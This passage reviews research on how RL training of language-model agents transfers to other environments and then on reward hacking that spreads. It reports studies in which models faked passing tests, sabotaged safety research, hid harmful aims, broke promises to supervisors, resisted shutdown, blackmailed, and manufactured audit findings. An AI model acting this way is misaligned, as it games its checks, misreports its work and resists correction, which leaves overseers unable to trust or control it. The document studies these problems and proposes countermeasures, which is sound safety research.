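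Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 150 steps in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld. They used two starting models, one already trained with 20 steps of RL on WebShop and the other given a warm start that included SciWorld demonstrations. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the last four checkpoints, which makes small differences in their results more reliable than those from a single run.

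Training the first starting model in ALFWorld raised its success rate there from 25.8% to 73.0% but lowered its success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training it in WebShop instead raised its success rate there to 58.0% and lowered its success rate in ALFWorld to 10.8%. Of the six scores outside the training environment, four fell and two, both on Sokoban, rose by 1.5 points or less. With the warm-started model, every score outside the training environment fell, most by five points or less.

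Liu and colleagues therefore ask which training environments do the least damage. They ranked the environments by how well the trained models did in the others, and SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism didn't explain the order, since an abstract box-pushing puzzle did better than a household simulator. They point instead to two properties:

| Training environment | Average characters per state | Average steps per episode | Rank for transfer |
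|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The character count is a proxy for how much the model has to read, and the step count for how much planning the task needs. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld involves less reading.

Neither measure is very convincing. Failed episodes count as 50 steps, and the environments rank in the same order by step count as by the warm-started model's failure rate. Step count may therefore reflect how hard each environment was for this model rather than how much planning it required. The paper's example Sokoban state is mostly the puzzle's fixed rules, so its high character count may not mean the model reads much new information each turn. Also, with four environments and two properties, almost any ranking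 would fit some explanation. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as indicative, not conclusive.

The results from Xi and colleagues also suggest that an environment's properties aren't enough to predict transfer. Of their five training environments, TextCraft transferred worst for the 3B model, with an average change of −0.7 points in the other environments, but best for the 7B model, with +6.7.

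Liu and colleagues tested whether models lose more in other environments simply because they improve more in the one they train in. Training on Sokoban for 300 steps raised the gain there from 36 to 68 points, but success in ALFWorld fell only from 20.5% to 19.2%. WebShop training left ALFWorld success at 10.8%, even though the gain in WebShop was only 23.6 points.

### Distractors and written reasoning

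Liu and colleagues tested whether reading more helps by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, the model might read about a rusty pan unrelated to its task. In WebShop it saw extra advertisements, and in Sokoban it saw objects in places it couldn't reach. The goals, moves and rewards stayed the same.

In another set of runs, they removed the reasoning that the model normally writes before each action. The table shows success rates in per cent for both changes, using only the first starting model.

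| Trained in, tested in | Before training | Standard RL | With distractors | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0.8 |
| ALFWorld, Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| WebShop, ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| WebShop, Sokoban | 12.5 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| Sokoban, ALFWorld | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Sokoban, WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 17.2 |

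Distractors recovered a good part of the loss in WebShop and ALFWorld without lowering scores in the training environment, but the models still did worse in both than before training. The two Sokoban scores fell slightly. Distractors also usually helped when training started from the warm-started model. After WebShop training, for instance, they raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% before training.

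Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer observations improve transfer. It is good evidence that adding distractors helps, but the added text also changed at random from one observation to the next. That variation could have caused the improvement, just as varying the prompts helped in Lin and colleagues' work. Adding a long passage that never changed would separate the effect of richer observations from the effect of variation.

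Removing the reasoning sometimes improved success in the training environment. For the model trained in ALFWorld, success there rose from 73.0% to 77.0%, but success in WebShop fell almost to zero. Liu and colleagues believe that a model acting without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. Removing reasoning also reduced the warm-started model's success in ALFWorld, from 17.0% to 4.5% after WebShop training and from 19.8% to 6.2% after SciWorld training.

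However, these models also had to act without reasoning during the tests, and the paper gives no score for the starting models under that condition. Some of the drop may therefore not come from training. Removing reasoning also raised several of the Sokoban scores, so reasoning doesn't always help transfer.

### What a warm start protects

Without the warm start, RL made no progress in SciWorld, even though the model started with a 3.1% success rate there. Those successes may have come from a few easy tasks, with none on most others. With the warm start, the success rate started at 18.0%, and RL raised it to 38.2%.

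The warm start also changed what later RL damaged. Its examples came from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop in a ratio of 19 to 3 to 1, with none from Sokoban. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after RL in another environment. (It omits WebShop after ALFWorld training, for which the paper prints two different scores.)

| RL in, tested in | Did the warm start cover the test environment? | No warm start | Warm start |
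|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, WebShop | Yes | 34.4 to 15.0 | 38.3 to 34.0 |
| Sokoban, ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 to 20.5 | 21.9 to 20.0 |
| WebShop, ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 to 10.8 | 21.9 to 17.0 |
| WebShop, Sokoban | No | 12.5 to 12.8 | 14.1 to 9.0 |
| ALFWorld, Sokoban | No | 12.5 to 14.0 | 14.1 to 9.8 |

Later RL did much less harm in environments that the warm start had covered. Only one in 23 of the warm-start examples came from WebShop, and Liu and colleagues did not filter the WebShop or ALFWorld episodes for success. They suggest that exposure to how an environment works is enough for the model to retain that knowledge.

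On Sokoban, the warm start had the opposite effect. Success held steady under later RL without a warm start but fell by four or five points with one. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which SFT strengthens the abilities it covers but makes others easier to lose. The evidence for that loss comes from a single environment that SFT did not cover, where every score was low, so it needs more testing than the evidence that SFT protects the abilities it covers.

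Choosing more varied warm-start examples may help. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models warm-started on different selections from the same pool of solutions and then given the same GRPO training. In environments left out of the warm start, a 7B model warm-started on the more diverse selection solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Because the RL stage included those environments, the result shows that variety helps a model learn from later RL, but not whether it protects skills that RL leaves out.

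### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include ALFWorld and WebShop, which makes their conflicting results easier to compare. After ALFWorld training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.2 in Liu et al. but rose from 28.6 to 34.3 with the 7B model in Xi et al. After WebShop training, the ALFWorld score fell from 25.8 to 10.8 in Liu et al. and only from 26.6 to 24.1 in Xi et al.

Differences between the starting models explain part of this. Llama's success rate in WebShop was near zero before its first 20 steps of RL, so the fall to 15.2% is mostly the loss of a newly learned skill. Compared with the original Llama model, 15.2% would be a gain. Xi and colleagues started from models without any such training.

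But RL doesn't always erase a skill that earlier RL taught. When Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model on WebShop and then on ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.0. They had trained it on WebShop until it stopped improving, and a skill that a model has only begun to learn may be easier to lose. This doesn't explain the fall in ALFWorld, because the first Llama starting model had not been trained on ALFWorld with RL.

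The interfaces differed too. Liu and colleagues listed the permitted actions in the prompts for all four environments, whereas Xi and colleagues listed them only in BabyAI. Without a list, a model can improve in a new environment just by writing valid actions more often, but a list leaves little room for that kind of gain. However, the 7B model gained the most in BabyAI, which does list its actions, so this can't be the full explanation.

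Scoring may also matter. Xi and colleagues used versions of WebShop and BabyAI that give partial credit, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. A model that buys a nearly correct item in WebShop more often would improve on the first measure but not on the second.

Another possible cause is the number of turns allowed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that the advantage of RL-trained models shrinks, and on some tasks reverses, when the models have few turns. They compared the next action a 4B model chose from identical positions before and after GRPO. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of positions in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game. When they inserted a mistake first, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Much of what the model learned from RL was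 how to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every test, while Liu and colleagues allowed 15 in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld. The 15-turn limit could have hidden some improvement in WebShop, but the ALFWorld score fell even with 50 turns.

The remaining possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 keeps or transfers more than Llama 3.1 under this kind of training. Neither study used the other's model, so the most useful next experiment would be to run both models in the same environments with the same prompts.

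### Training on many games at once

In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27B model with GRPO on 22 puzzle games at once. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths are valid. The player has to work out the rule from rejected attempts.

They then tested the model on 17 private games whose rules were absent from training. Their score compares how many actions the model and people need over the first five levels of each game, and 100 is roughly human efficiency. RL raised the score from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. This shows transfer to new rules, but from a very low base. Without RL, the same model scored 6.4 when it could reason at length before acting, which it could not do in the training experiment.

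All the games share the same kind of board, moves and feedback, so they test changed rules more than new environments. Ning and colleagues also tested the trained model on four outside benchmarks of discovery and hypothesis testing, where its scores rose by 4.1 points on average. It improved by 4.8 points at deciphering invented codes and by 2.3 at choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses.

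A 9B model learned nothing from the same training. It may have solved too few levels to produce useful differences between attempts for GRPO. Failed attempts still earned different rewards because each call to the model reduced the reward by 0.005 points, but this penalty favours trying more moves per call over finding the rule. Over the maximum of 300 calls, the penalty totals 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for solving a level.

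In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on a still more varied set of 100 games. On new instances of those games, its average return rose from 0.01 to 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. They did not test it on unseen games. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that need a single answer, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for a copy trained by RL on maths and 59.0% for one trained on code.

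Some of that gain may come from the model finishing more answers. The share of responses that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%, and the maths-trained copy did better under tighter limits. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on a hundred games and found no clear change on maths contests or software tasks.

*LatentGym* (2026) describes training models with RL in three environments and testing them in a fourth, leaving out each of the four in turn. It is the nearest RL counterpart to Tajwar and colleagues' DPO experiment, which trained on nine groups of tasks and tested on a tenth. Each trained model earned more reward than the untrained one in the environment left out of its training. The average gain was 14%, and the largest gains were in Hangman and a number-guessing game. The two experiments used different games and scores, so their results don't show whether online RL or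 DPO transfers better.

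## Rewards that can be gamed: unwanted behaviour that transfers

A model that learns to cheat during training may also cheat on tasks it has never seen, so transfer isn't always good. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when an assistant exploits the habits of a simulated user. Most of the evidence on how it transfers comes from online RL, though one important experiment used SFT. None of the evidence covers DPO or compares the methods on the same flawed task.

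### From faked tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because a model could cheat in them. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass without running.

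The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although it had not been rewarded for this behaviour. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When given code to work on for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. It also cooperated with malicious actors.

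These rates don't estimate what ordinary RL would produce, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked. But the timing suggests that learning to cheat, rather than just reading about it, caused the change.

Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, while the bad behaviour persisted in agent tasks. Three other countermeasures worked better:

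- preventing the model from cheating in the first place;
- using more varied prompts in the safety training;
- telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting cut the spread of bad behaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. The spread probably fell because cheating with permission is a way of following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't also reward a general willingness to break rules. The remedy is only partial, since the model still learns to cheat, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable generalisation.

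### Imitation can spread cheating too

Unwanted behaviour can transfer even when the model receives no reward during training. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Each prompt included the grading method, and the example answer exploited it instead of doing the task well.

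The trained models cheated in new settings too. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also encouraged users to harm people, fantasised about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, although nothing like that appeared in the training examples.

The two experiments show that using a fixed dataset isn't enough to prevent cheating from spreading to other tasks. In SFT the developer has to put the cheating into the data, or fail to remove it, whereas in RL the model can find it during training. The experiments can't show which method spreads cheating more, because they used different models, tasks and tests.

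### Doing what the grader wants

A model can also pursue reward without cheating. Suppose a grader rewards honesty, and the model answers honestly because it expects that reward. It scores the same as a model that is honest for its own sake, but the two may behave differently if the grader changes. Højmark and colleagues call the first model's tendency reward-seeking, and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

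The researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader preferred by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described those preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt isn't a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer that looks best. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

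In one version, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy of the model learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the grader gap is

$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over users'. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. When Højmark and colleagues tried a version without the conflict, models made this kind of inference and the results were misleading.

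They applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run, though more strongly in some tests than in others. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, so later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to any preference described in the documents.

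The difference was much larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
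|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model valued honesty, but its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

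### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known preferences. They used SFT to train three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The training also shows that SFT can teach a model to please its grader if the examples are designed to do so.

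*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes another check with two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but much less for Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had learned cheating less thoroughly.

The o3 results are harder to generalise because they come from one training run and the tests were mostly about coding, where RL had probably been heavy. The finished o3 model also had further training. A later checkpoint might understand better what a grader is, which could make the documents about graders more effective even if what the model pursues hasn't changed. The flat results for the other authorities make this less likely but don't exclude it.

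In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards. This was a small course project, and Olmo's RL may have been too short or too different from o3's, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every RL run makes a model seek reward.

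### Why more varied training might make it worse

When a model learns the wrong behaviour, the usual remedy is to make the training tasks more varied. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known game-playing agent that had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin around during training would make running right fail, so the agent would have to learn to go to the coin.

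Adding varied tasks works less well against reward-seeking than against other shortcuts, because designers can't separate the reward from what the model is pursuing. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well however many tasks they add. More variety may even favour reward-seeking by making other shortcuts less useful.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

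A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader wants. At first, the trick is 1,000 times as likely. Every training update in an environment multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01, and there are 1,000 updates in total, divided equally between $K$ environments. A local trick gains from $1000/K$ updates, while reward-seeking gains from all 1,000. After training, the weight of reward-seeking relative to the trick is

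$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 1.01^{\,1000-1000/K}$$

| Environments | Updates that strengthen each trick | Updates that strengthen reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.7 |

The trick stays ahead of reward-seeking when there is one environment, but reward-seeking overtakes it when there are ten, even though the rewards are the same. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely.

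However, the example leaves out the behaviour that developers want, which is to read the instructions carefully and do what the user asked. This also works in many environments, so it would gain from all 1,000 updates too. Training on varied environments favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't by itself favour one general strategy over another that earns the same reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the intended behaviour when the graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. If 5% of the tasks reward a wrong answer, a reward-seeking model can earn the reward on those tasks too, while a model that does what the user intended will not.

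Adding environments also makes such mistakes harder to avoid. If each environment has a 2% chance of containing an exploitable fault, the chance of at least one fault is 18% with ten environments and 87% with a hundred. (This assumes that the faults are independent, but environments built by the same team may share them.)

Variety in training remains useful even if the prediction is right. It helped models cope with renamed moves, new interfaces and unfamiliar games, and varied safety training was one of the countermeasures that worked in Anthropic's experiment. The prediction does mean that better scores on unseen tasks don't prove a model has learned the intended lesson, especially if the same kind of grader scores those tasks. The o3 study doesn't test the prediction directly, because it followed a single run and didn't vary the number of environments. A direct test would train copies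 of one model with equal compute on few or many environments, then measure the grader gap in each copy.

### What a developer can check before training

With SFT, a developer can read or search every response that the model will be trained to copy. With DPO, the developer can also see which response each pair favours, but not which other responses will gain probability if both become less likely. Before online RL, the developer can inspect the prompts, environment and scorer and sample episodes from the starting model, but can't inspect the episodes that will matter later because they don't exist yet.

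Sampling episodes before training can easily miss a rare way of cheating. If a model cheats successfully once in 10,000 episodes, a developer who reads 500 episodes has a 95% chance of seeing no cheating. A training run of 100,000 episodes would contain about ten cases even if the rate never rose. On a hard task, the cheating episode might be the only success in its group, and GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly.

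Being able to read the training data offers only limited protection, though. The tasks and answers in *School of Reward Hacks* were harmless, so a filter for harmful content would have found little to remove. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT, whose traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. Other answers from the original teacher evidently still passed on the traits, and the researchers could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

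Live training has an advantage because developers can watch new behaviour appear and stop the run, but they won't catch everything by reading what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about being graded.

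When developers catch a model gaming its reward, they can sometimes repair the reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models over many turns and uncover bad behaviour. Their first reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Their second was a pass-or-fail reward on target models with a planted behaviour, and it led to aggressive, manipulative questioning. The auditor also learned to state conclusions it had not established.

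They kept training with online RL, but had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a reward that was harder to game. They also used harmless targets for half of the training, so that an auditor that always reported a problem would lose reward. The resulting model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused harmless targets. It also did well in a different interface on harder targets, whose bad behaviour had been trained into them instead of written in their prompts.
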